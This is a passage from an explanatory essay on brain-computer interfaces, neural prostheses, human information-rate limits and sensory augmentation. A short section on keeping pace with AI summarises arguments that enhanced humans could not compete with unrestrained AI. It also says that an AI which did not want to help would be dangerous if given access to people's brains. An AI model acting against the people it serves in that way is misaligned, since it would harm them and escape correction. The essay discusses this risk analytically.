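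Both monkeys beat chance within the first few trials on new sets of electrodes. When the phosphenes formed no familiar letter, the monkeys were still guessing after a hundred trials. So they had probably recognised the letters and not just learned which pattern earned a reward, although choosing between two known letters is far easier than reading.

*Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed the same animals for at least three years and found that the implants did not last. In one monkey, the share of tested electrodes that produced a phosphene fell from 98% to 24% over 20 months. In the other, it fell from 93% to 5% in about three months. The monkeys' natural sight also suffered. They detected a small spot of light only about 65% of the time in the part of their view that the implanted cortex handles,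 compared with over 90% in most of their view. Scar-like tissue had grown around the arrays and pressed into the brain. A sighted user would therefore be risking real vision for a few dots of light, whereas a blind patient has little sight there to lose.

The first detailed human test of this kind of array was smaller. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (2021), Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues reported on a 57-year-old woman, completely blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* adds that 88 of the electrodes produced phosphenes and that she learned to recognise letters such as I, L and O. Surgeons removed the array without complications.

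A team led by the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), which uses several times as many electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports that the first participant received 400 electrodes and the second 512. A third received 544 in May 2026, according to Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* (2026), which also reports that the device has improved participants' ability to navigate and do basic visual tasks.

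The users' vision has improved only relative to total blindness. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that the team compares the view to looking through the holes of a colander. Users cannot read or recognise faces with the implant, and they still need a cane or guide dog. None of the three has had lasting side effects from surgery. So far they have used the system in a laboratory, and the team plans to try it in daily life next.

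Orion, another implant, has only 60 electrodes, which sit on the brain's surface. In six years of results from six participants, fewer than 4% of the electrodes failed, and the one serious adverse event was a seizure early in the study, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that users could locate targets the size of a fist and detect a moving bar. Orion is much less precise than the monkeys' arrays but has lasted far better, and no implant has yet combined precision with durability.

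Better calibration could get more out of the electrodes people already have. In Spain, surgeons implanted 96 electrodes that both stimulate and record in a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a brain injury. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* describes how his cortex's response varied with what it was already doing. The researchers therefore trained a neural network, f, to predict the response r from two inputs, the stimulation pattern s and the activity b just before it:

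r ≈ f(s, b)

The researchers then chose a target response and searched for the stimulation settings that should come closest to producing it. UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* reports that the resulting patterns produced the target responses more accurately than conventional patterns and used less current. The recorded response also predicted the shape, size, brightness and colour of what the man saw better than the stimulation settings did. An implant could therefore partly calibrate itself from recordings, without asking the user about every electrode.

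More capable AI should help a great deal with this kind of search. But the search needs a target, and nobody knows which response would look like a face to this man. Researchers can't record it because he can no longer see faces. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) takes another approach, choosing where to stimulate with artificial neural networks that model the visual system. The team tested the networks' predictions in monkeys, aiming to produce perceptions of whole objects.

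Recovery of natural sight can make it harder to measure how much an implant helps. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind participant who regained some natural sight after implantation and stimulation. Trials therefore need to compare performance with the device on and off.

Neuralink has not yet reported implanting Blindsight, its planned vision implant, in a person. Elon Musk had said the first implantation could take place in early 2026, according to Insight News' *Musk says Neuralink could restore vision to blind next year*. In December 2026, Delgado's *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* reported that Musk was still promising it "soon". The FDA has named Blindsight a "breakthrough device", a status that can speed up review but does not permit sales.

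Musk also says, in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*, that Blindsight will work for people who have never seen. A researcher on the Spanish trial disagrees. In Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality*, he explains that the visual cortex of someone born blind never fully develops the ability to see and is used for other functions, such as language. Better electrodes would not change that. The ICVP trial accepts only people who had normal or near-normal sight for at least their first ten years.

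People whose retina still partly works may not need a brain implant. In July 2026 Science Corp received approval to sell an eye implant in Europe, as Landymore reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*.

### Artificial touch

Stimulation has done more for touch than for vision, because a few well-placed sensations can be useful without forming a picture. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh worked with a man whose spinal cord injury had paralysed his arms and legs. Electrodes in his motor cortex let him control a robotic arm, and others stimulated the part of his cortex that registers touch. When the robotic fingers gripped an object, sensors triggered the stimulation, and he felt the contact in his own palm and fingers. A firmer grip produced a stronger current.

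He had practised with the arm for about two years using sight alone. In 2021 the team reported his results on a standard test of picking up and moving objects, from four sessions with touch and four without.

| Measure | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a successful attempt | 20.9 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Median time spent trying to grasp the object | 13.3 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
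| Attempts completed in under 5 seconds | 1 of 108 | 15 of 108 |
| Median score, out of 27 | 17 | 21 |

Touch made him faster, but he completed about as many attempts without it. In a second task, he had two minutes at a time to move an object from the left side of a table to the right as often as he could. He made 352 transfers with touch and 315 without, a difference that could be due to chance. He was the only participant, so the size of the benefit may differ in other people. Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement, because his scores fell back to their old level when the sensation stopped.

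The benefit was immediate, probably because the sensation felt like what it represented. *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication* reports a less natural arrangement, in which nerve stimulation signaled a virtual hand's position through a feeling in the participant's index finger. He was slightly slower with this feedback, and the researchers suspect he was still learning to interpret it. Other teams have since timed pulses across several electrodes in the touch cortex so that people feel an edge or something moving over the skin.

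### Memory prostheses

Memory implants target the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need for forming new memories of facts and events. The trials use a fairly narrow test of memory, in which a patient sees an image, waits briefly and then has to pick it out from several others. Some trials also test later whether the patient recognises the image.

The device first records the patient's neurons during this task. A model then learns how firing in one part of the hippocampus leads to firing in the next when the patient remembers correctly. On later trials, the device stimulates the hippocampus with the pattern the model predicts for successful storage. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury did about 35% better in the first human trial. It cautions that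 nobody has yet established how far the result applies to larger groups or other tasks.

A 2024 trial gave more mixed results. Researchers used each patient's own brain activity to create fixed stimulation patterns for particular categories of image. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* reports that performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category. Memory improved in about 15% of combinations and worsened in 7% or 8%. With so many comparisons, some of those changes would have appeared by chance.

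Steady high-frequency pulses to the hippocampus, a simpler form of stimulation, have often made memory worse. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* suggests that the model-based method may avoid this because it follows the patient's own firing patterns and delivers no more than 20 pulses a second. Patients in these trials still had to look at each image, and the stimulation only helped to store it, so the trials are not evidence that a device could upload a skill.

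### What healthy users might gain

A healthy person's senses already work better than a brain implant. A headset can show millions of pixels through working eyes, while the largest ICVP implant has 544 electrodes. Artificial touch has a clearer use, since someone operating a distant robot could feel what it was holding. A vibrating glove could provide some of this feedback without surgery, but the user would have to learn what the vibrations meant. Healthy people may be more attracted to implants that let them perceive signals humans cannot naturally sense.

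Changing mood would probably interest more people, but the evidence comes almost entirely from patients. Magnetic stimulation helps some people with depression, usually over weeks of daily sessions. Electrodes deep in the brain have helped some severe cases, but two randomised trials in the 2010s found no significant advantage over sham stimulation. In Parkinson's disease, deep brain stimulation has occasionally caused euphoria and reckless behaviour. Stimulation can evidently raise mood above its normal level, but those patients also lost some of their judgement. A user's satisfaction would be poor evidence that the settings were right, because the device, or someone tampering with it, could be producing that satisfaction.

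For memory, a healthy hippocampus may have less room for improvement than an injured one, and the losses in the 2024 trial would matter more to someone who started with nothing wrong. Recognising a picture a little later is also very different from remembering a course of study. To show a worthwhile benefit, a trial would need to find that weeks or months later, people remembered more of what they had chosen to learn and remembered other things at least as well as before. Many of the patients tested so far already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, whereas healthy volunteers would need brain surgery to take part.

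## Whether a faster interface would make a faster mind

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, believes that people think quickly but communicate slowly, and that a high-capacity implant would remove the delay. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him saying in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. He made the case again in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (每经网, 2026). He put the human peak at about 100 bits per second and said that computers exchange trillions. For an AI working at that speed, he said, talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He also expects faster communication to make it easier to align AI with what people want.

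The case for a faster interface depends on thought being much faster than speech. If people think at roughly the speed they talk, a faster connection would have little extra to carry.

### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers are enough to identify one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. A person's information rate depends on how many different things they could do in the next second. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in a second, which comes to about 10 bits per second.

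He and Zheng, neuroscientists at Caltech, calculate the figure for a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that each character of English carries only about 1 bit of information, compared with nearly 5 for a free choice among 26 letters and a space. The figure is low because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

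Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests in which people take in information before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. In another contest, a memory champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and later recalled the order. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in roughly 18 bits per second.

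| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Tetris at a high rank | About 7 |
| Fast typing | 10 |
| Professional StarCraft play | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figures depend partly on the method. Zheng and Meister's typing formula gives 13 bits per second for speech at 160 words a minute. The estimate of 39 is higher mainly because it uses less context to predict what the speaker will say next. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second. The rate can also vary with difficulty. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor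 Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that it rose when a tracking task became harder. Ten bits per second is best treated as an order of magnitude, but none of these measurements comes close to a thousand.

The senses take in far more information than a person's behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and that the roughly 6 million in each eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. Even a single neuron in the cortex may carry about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour.

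Nobody knows why people's output is so slow, but part of the reason seems to be that they follow one train of thought at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that people feel they think faster than they do because they could think any of a thousand things in the next second, and they mistake those options for simultaneous thoughts. They call this "the Musk illusion" and predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

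### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimate omits the unconscious control of movement. They hold that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord take part in this control, and that it accounts for most of the information a person processes (summarised in Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Someone who trips on a kerb, for example, adjusts dozens of muscles without deciding to. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument behind the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

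Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* estimates how much information the body's movement carries. It assumes 14 main joint groups, each with 10 possible positions, recorded 10 times a second. Each position is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. This treats every position as equally likely at every moment, just as counting 5 bits per letter treats every letter as equally likely. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, so the estimate is too high. But ten positions per joint is very coarse, so the true figure could still be well above 10 bits per second.

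Unconscious control matters much more to a paralysed person who wants a robotic arm to move naturally than to a healthy person who wants to think faster, because a healthy person's body already handles it. Paradromics is also right that describing the Grand Canyon to a blind person is no substitute for letting them see it. That is a good reason to build high-capacity sensory implants, but it has little bearing on the speed of thought. Paradromics itself acknowledges that the slow rate seems to undercut stories of transcendence through brain implants.

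It is harder to tell whether people have a faster stream of thought that never affects their behaviour, because every test depends on what they eventually do or report. The contests are still evidence against much faster hidden thinking, since a champion who could use it would win easily.

### Bostrom's case against extra input

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom makes a related argument about signals going into the brain. He notes that the retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a visual cortex that is very good at extracting meaning from them. The eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit a billion bits per second, but the retina compresses the image before sending it on. Xie and Alanwar trace the 10 million figure to recordings from guinea pigs, whose retinas send about 875,000 bits per second, scaled up to the million output fibres of a human eye.

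Bostrom argues that more input would barely speed up thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so a device that did their work would be a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considers another name for human-level AI. He adds that anyone who could build one could run it outside the skull and avoid surgery. He also cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency and verbal memory.

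This is hard to answer for text and data. Someone who reads at 45 bits per second uses a tiny fraction of what the eye can carry, so a second route into the brain would not relieve any shortage. Gains are more likely in output, which is much slower. Volunteers in a large Finnish study typed an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. Speaking at 160 words a minute is about three times as fast. An implant that worked at the speed of speech would therefore help most typists, but dictation already does that. To go faster than speech, people would have to decide what to say more quickly than they do now.

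An implant could still save effort. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, reports that a participant in Neuralink's trial for people who cannot speak used his implant to call up the AI agent Grok and give it a task. A healthy user could do the same silently but would save little time. A ten-word question takes about four seconds to say aloud, and a 120-word answer takes 30 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, the average speed Xie and Alanwar cite. Making the question instantaneous would cut the exchange from 34 seconds to 30. People might benefit more from asking questions they now don't bother to ask.

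Some thoughts are also hard to put into words. Picking one face out of a billion takes about 30 bits, which a fast typist produces in three seconds, or about six words, yet nobody can describe a face that precisely in so few words. Trying to describe a face can also impair memory of it. Xie and Alanwar describe a replication in which people who put a face into words 20 minutes after watching a video were 16 percentage points less likely to identify it. When people described it straight away, the drop was 4 points.

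A decoder that drew the remembered face could therefore be an improvement without exceeding 10 bits per second. It would be difficult to train, because nobody else can see the memory and check the drawing against it. The user could correct a series of sketches, but people can already do that on a screen without an implant. The implant would have to produce a better first sketch to be worth having.

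### What SONIC measures

Paradromics' implant has scored far above 10 bits per second on SONIC, a benchmark the company proposed for comparing implants. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, tested the implant in two sheep. They played rapid sequences of pure tones and recorded from 421 electrodes in the auditory cortex. A neural network then used the activity from 10 to 60 milliseconds after each tone's onset to predict which tone the sheep had heard.

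The team calculated how much the decoder's guesses revealed about the tones:

information rate = tones per second × [H(tone) − H(tone | guess)]

H(tone) is the uncertainty about a tone before anyone looks at the brain data, and H(tone | guess) is the uncertainty that remains after the decoder's guess. The rate peaked with tones lasting about 10 milliseconds, or about 100 tones a second. At that speed, 200 bits per second is 2 bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart. The rate averaged 201.9 bits per second in one sheep and 230.1 in the other, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The preprint, *SONIC*, also reports more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

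This is a good test of hardware. Sound can carry plenty of information and the auditory cortex responds quickly, so a low score would point to the implant or its decoder. But the sheep did not choose the tones or try to communicate. The researchers chose the message, played it to the sheep and decoded it from a sensory area, where information rates are high anyway. Paradromics' *Think Fast* explains that the company's demonstration of fluent text also worked this way, with staff assigning a sequence of five tones to each character and playing the sequences to the sheep. Paradromics says that performance on SONIC "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

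Spare capacity would still help someone who uses the implant to speak. The extra information could reduce errors or shorten the delay, and might show when the user has noticed a mistake.

### From recording to expression

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how an implant can score 200 bits per second while its user manages far less. Jiang separates three quantities that people often lump together as bandwidth:

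- Interface capacity is how much neural activity the device can record or stimulate.
- Decodable states are the differences in brain activity that a computer can recognise, whether or not the person means to communicate them.
- Confirmed expression is what the person selects and accepts as their own message.

The speech implant that a man with ALS used at home records far more data than it outputs. Its 256 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second, produce nearly 8 million measurements a second. Software reduces these to 25,600 numbers a second, then to text at 56 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. SONIC measures decodable information, so its 200 bits per second describe a stage between the raw measurements and the text.

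A computer can decode some brain activity that should never be sent as a message. A word may be active in the brain because the person is considering it, reading it or trying not to say it. A person may also prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang argues that as implants detect more of these states, the user's ability to select and confirm what to send increasingly limits the speed of communication.

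*World's fastest brain-computer interface* measured a gap of this kind with scalp electrodes. The decoder extracted an average of 701 bits per minute about flickering patterns that participants watched, but participants could use only 183 bits per minute to control the system. The design caused much of the gap, so a better interface would have narrowed it without anyone thinking faster. Each choice among 32 targets conveyed 5 bits and took 1.5 seconds, which limited control to 200 bits per minute however well the decoder worked.

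AI could also produce far more text from each choice. If it drafts eight replies to an email, picking one takes 3 bits of information, whether the replies are ten words long or a thousand. The user still has to read the reply to know what it says, which is slow. If they approve it unread, very little of what it says comes from them.

Jiang expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and decode signals more reliably, followed by diminishing returns. Good evidence from patients supports the early gains, but the diminishing returns are a prediction. Jiang bases that prediction partly on the fact that brain rhythms have kept similar speeds across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, perhaps because muscles set the pace. Muscles may explain the timing of movement, but this does not show that abstract thought must keep the same pace. Jiang leaves open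 how fast an inner stream of plans or meanings might run.

### Uploading skills and knowledge

Learning raises the same problem for information going into the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. A typical American home internet connection could deliver that in about two minutes. So getting the data to the brain would be easy compared with working out which of its roughly 100 trillion connections to change.

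Jiang argues that bodily skills do not exist as finished files that could be copied. A pianist's brain activity suits the reach, strength and sense of touch of one pair of hands. The same pattern in another person would send commands to fingers that respond differently. Riding a bicycle likewise depends on constant adjustment among the brain, muscles, balance organs and bicycle, which people learn by making errors, sensing them and correcting them.

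This rules out copying one pianist's skill straight into someone else, but a superintelligence might instead measure the learner's brain and body, simulate years of practice and work out the changes that practice would have made. Much of a skill must be stored in the nervous system, since people can still ride a bicycle after years without one. Changing the brain would not strengthen a weak hand, and errors in the simulation would leave the learner with some practice to do, but this might take a few weeks rather than ten years of lessons. No existing device could make such changes, and Jiang thinks implants are more likely to speed up ordinary learning through better feedback and well-timed stimulation.

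Jiang sets aside factual and abstract knowledge, which does not depend on a particular pair of hands. But learning it still depends on what the person already knows. To understand a new theorem, someone has to connect it to other mathematics, recognize when it applies and perhaps give up a mistaken belief. A device would therefore have to tailor each upload to the person receiving it.

### Keeping pace with AI

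Musk's own figures show how hard it would be to keep up with AI. If computers exchange a trillion bits per second and people exchange 100, an implant that made people ten times faster would still leave them a billion times slower than computers. The comparison is loose, because most of what computers exchange is raw data rather than considered choices. But AI also has an advantage in processing, which faster communication would not reduce.

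Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, reject the idea that enhancement could let humans keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare it to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but engineers would build fast cars long before they could build one. They also argue that if a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

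The argument is convincing for anyone who hopes to compete with unrestrained AI. It also weakens Musk's point about alignment. A comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an advanced AI that wanted to help would understand ordinary speech very well, so the main bottleneck would be the speed of human thought. If the AI did not want to help, giving it access to people's brains would be dangerous. A faster link might let people correct an AI sooner, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong.

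The essay itself argues that people must enhance themselves before they lose control of AI. Its author guessed that enhancement would take about 15 years and that people had about six years of control left. Since then, implants have restored speech and movement to patients, but none has made a healthy person reason better. The same comment suggests that enhancement would keep people competitive for a few weeks or months at most, and that to be worthwhile it would have to improve early decisions, such as how to align the first very capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also favour making people smarter, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for halting AI research.

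This more modest case is stronger, because a small improvement in judgement could matter a lot if it came before an irreversible decision. But brain implants are a weak candidate for providing that improvement. According to the comment, much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which an implant in an adult cannot repeat. Developers would also need time to show that a device improved judgement and not just confidence, and superintelligence would probably arrive first unless AI development slowed down.

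### Replacing or extending brain tissue

Changing the brain itself could get around limits that a better connection cannot. Suppose surgeons replaced some tissue with electronics that did the same work k times faster. If that tissue had accounted for a share p of the time a thought takes, the overall speed-up would be:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If electronics a thousand times faster took over half the work of thinking, the speed of thought would not quite double, because the other half would still run at its old speed. Even if they took over 90%, the gain would be less than tenfold. This quantifies Bostrom's point that nearly the whole brain would need upgrading, and by then the result would be much closer to mind uploading than to an implant.

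The formula assumes that the steps of a thought happen in sequence. Extra tissue might instead allow several trains of thought at once. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the gap between what the senses take in and what people do with it would be smaller. If a small circuit limits people to one thought at a time, changing it might help far more than adding electrodes, but if the limit comes from how the whole brain coordinates itself, there may be no small change to make. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the magazine that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but added that nobody knows why it exists.

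*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares connecting a brain to a machine with adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In Kitamura's model, a machine can add unlimited processing power, but a person's own decisions remain limited by how much information their brain can exchange with it. Extra living tissue raises that limit, but the more tissue is added, the greater the risk of changing who the person is. Kitamura therefore favours combining the two, so that the machine does part of the work and less tissue is needed.

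These conclusions follow largely from the model's assumptions. Kitamura counts added tissue as part of the person's brain but always treats a machine as external. Yet neurons that had never shared the person's experiences might feel as foreign as a machine, and electronics that gradually took over from dying cells might not feel foreign at all. The model also assumes that new tissue would connect usefully with the old, which nobody knows how to achieve.

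## Adding new senses

A new sense, such as one for infrared light or magnetic north, needs a sensor, a code that turns the sensor's readings into signals the nervous system can carry, and a user who learns what those signals mean. Ordinary electronics already detect magnetic fields, radio waves and radioactivity, so most of the difficulty is in the code and the learning. Researchers have sent new signals through the skin, through altered or precisely controlled normal cells in the eye, and through electrodes in the cortex.

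### Through the skin

Sensory substitution delivers information through a sense that does not normally carry it. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues turned camera images into patterns of pressure on the skin, and blind people learned to recognise and locate objects from those patterns. The same method can deliver information that humans cannot naturally sense.

The feelSpace belt contains an electronic compass and a ring of 30 small vibrating elements. It vibrates at whichever point on the waist faces north. If someone facing north turns east, the vibration moves from the stomach to the left hip, so the wearer can learn how the signal changes with each movement.

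In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues had nine people wear the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. Five controls without belts spent as much time moving around outdoors as the wearers did, about an hour and a half a day. To test navigation, the team had participants walk a winding path of about 20 metres while memorising numbers, then try to return to the start. Neither group improved significantly. The path may have been too short for the belt to help, because the inner ear's balance organs can keep track of turns over that distance.

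The wearers' descriptions of space changed much more than their scores. Eight of the nine said they had developed a new spatial perception, and none of the controls did. They described knowing how streets and buildings lay in relation to one another, including places they could not see, rather than feeling a magnetic field. One said space was "getting wider and deeper". Some used the signal without noticing the vibration. The researchers had asked both groups to pay attention to how they perceived space, but only the wearers had a device that gave them a reason to expect a change. Giving the controls belts that vibrated without pointing north would have made a better test.

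A larger study did find better navigation. Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks. The wearers then explored a virtual city for two and a half hours while the belt signalled the city's north. A control group of 26 explored the city without one.

| Task in the virtual city | Advantage of the belt group (difference in medians) |
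|---|---|
| Pointing towards a building out of sight | 9.8° more accurate |
| Putting a building back in the right direction | 8.1° more accurate |
| Turning the building to face the right way | 27.6° more accurate |
| Putting the building at the right distance | 21.7 metres more accurate |
| Finding the way to a building | 43.9 seconds faster |

The belt group also pointed north about 80° more accurately with the belt switched off, but nobody had told the controls where north was. The other gains are more informative, though they are small compared with the differences between individuals. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the controls had no six-week training of any kind. The statistical tests also made the results look more certain than they are, because they treated about 3,000 pointing attempts per group as independent observations when the groups had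 only 27 and 26 people.

Training probably mattered, since an earlier experiment found that the belt did not improve pointing when people used it in a virtual city without practising first. It is less clear that feeling north is better than seeing it, and a third group with an on-screen compass would have helped to settle that. The belt may be most useful to people who cannot glance at a compass. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* reports that two blind users found their way around better and felt safer outdoors.

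### Through altered cells in the eye

Most people see colour using three types of cone cell in the retina. L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. The brain tells colours apart by comparing the responses of the three types, because a single type can respond identically to a dim light at its best wavelength and a brighter light at another.

Male squirrel monkeys lack the gene for the L pigment and are red-green colour-blind. *Gene therapy cures colour blindness* (Dean, 2009) describes how US researchers gave adult males the human version of the gene, using a virus injected under the retina. Five months later, two of them could pick out a red pattern on a background of grey dots, according to *Gene therapy makes monkeys see red* (Progress Educational Trust). An adult brain could therefore use a third cone type it had lacked in infancy.

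Giving humans a fourth cone type would be a bigger step than giving male squirrel monkeys a third. Some female squirrel monkeys naturally have three types, so the males' brains may already have had the circuits to use the third. Few humans, if any, have colour vision with a fourth dimension. Even gene therapy for colour blindness is at an early stage. *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, a 2026 review, describes mouse models as useful for developing gene therapies that "may soon benefit patients" with inherited colour vision deficiencies.

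Infrared light poses a different problem, because each photon carries too little energy to trigger the eye's pigments. A photon's energy depends on its wavelength:

energy in electronvolts = 1,240 / wavelength in nanometres

A near-infrared photon at 980 nanometres carries 1.27 electronvolts of energy, but the eye's pigments need about 1.6 to respond. Some nanoparticles can absorb two or more infrared photons and emit a single visible one, a process called upconversion. Two photons at 980 nanometres supply 2.53 electronvolts, enough to produce a green photon, which carries 2.32.

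In *Mammalian Near-Infrared Image Vision through Injectable and Self-Powered Retinal Nanoantennae*, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave mice infrared vision by injecting upconversion nanoparticles under the retina, where they attached to the light-sensitive cells. *Recent Progress of Rare‐Earth Doped Upconversion Nanoparticles* reports that the treated mice's pupils then shrank under infrared light, while those of untreated mice did not, and that a water maze confirmed that the treated mice could sense it. The team found no damage to normal vision, but the neuroscientist Gregory Schwartz told The Scientist, in *Nanoparticles let mice see near infrared light*, that the tests were somewhat crude and could have missed subtler problems.

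Contact lenses can let people see infrared without an injection. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) put upconverting particles into soft lenses in *Near-infrared spatiotemporal color vision in humans*. Optics and Photonics News' *Infrared Contacts Promise Super-Human Vision* reports that volunteers could recognise spatial patterns and timed signals in infrared. One version turns three infrared bands into red, green and blue, so the wearer can tell them apart.

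These lenses work only with infrared from an LED source, according to mivision's *Infrared Contact Lenses Give Super Vision*. The team is trying to make them more sensitive, but upconversion is inefficient in weak light because each particle has to collect at least two photons before their energy dissipates. The developers also hope that rescuers could use the lenses to see objects that give off heat. Critics quoted by DW say that night-vision devices are easier to use and much more powerful. The critics are right about body heat. Human skin radiates most strongly at around 9,500 nanometres, where a photon carries only 0.13 electronvolts, so a particle would have to combine about a dozen of them to trigger the eye.

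An electronic device can convert infrared to visible light without combining photons. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* describes one in which an infrared detector produces electrical charge that powers the emission of visible light. The device's output rises in proportion to the infrared it receives, and it shows different infrared bands in different colours. It works more like a compact night-vision display than a change to the eye.

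### Through control of single cones

The sensitivities of the three cone types overlap. Any light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both, so some combinations of cone activity never occur in ordinary vision. If L, M and S stand for how strongly each type responds, the colour apart from its brightness is

(l, m, s) = (L, M, S) / (L + M + S)

Activity in M cones alone would give (0, 1, 0), which no natural light can produce.

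Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce a new color with a laser system called Oz. They first identified the type of each of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of a person's retina. Oz then tracked the eye's tiny movements with infrared imaging and fired 100,000 pulses of visible laser light a second at chosen cones. Participants saw a square less than twice as wide as the full moon, a little to one side of where they were looking. When Oz aimed only at M cones, the square looked an intense blue-green, which the team named "olo".

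To find out whether olo was outside the normal range, participants tried to match it with light of a single wavelength, the most saturated kind that exists. They could do so only by adding white light to olo:

olo + white = teal, so olo = teal − white

The teal in that equation lies on the edge of the normal range, and taking white away from it gives a colour beyond the edge. As a strong control, the researchers deliberately aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, and the effect disappeared: people saw the laser's ordinary colour. The study had only five participants, three of whom were among its authors, although none knew which condition they were seeing. The team estimates that two-thirds of the laser light that cones captured went to neighbours of the intended cone, so nobody has yet seen pure olo.

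Olo is a new colour by the standard of colour matching, since no mixture of ordinary lights looks the same. But participants described it with names such as "teal" and "green", which suggests a more extreme version of a familiar hue rather than something as different from blue-green as red is. Olo extends the range of colours a person can see, but it doesn't add a fourth dimension to colour vision, which would be much closer to a new sense.

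Oz might eventually test that too. Fong and colleagues propose treating some of a person's cones as if they contained a different pigment, then seeing whether the brain learns to use the difference. This would show what a fourth cone type might be like without changing anyone's genes. Learning to use it would probably take a lot of practice, and participants currently have to keep their gaze fixed while they use the equipment.

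### Through electrodes in the cortex

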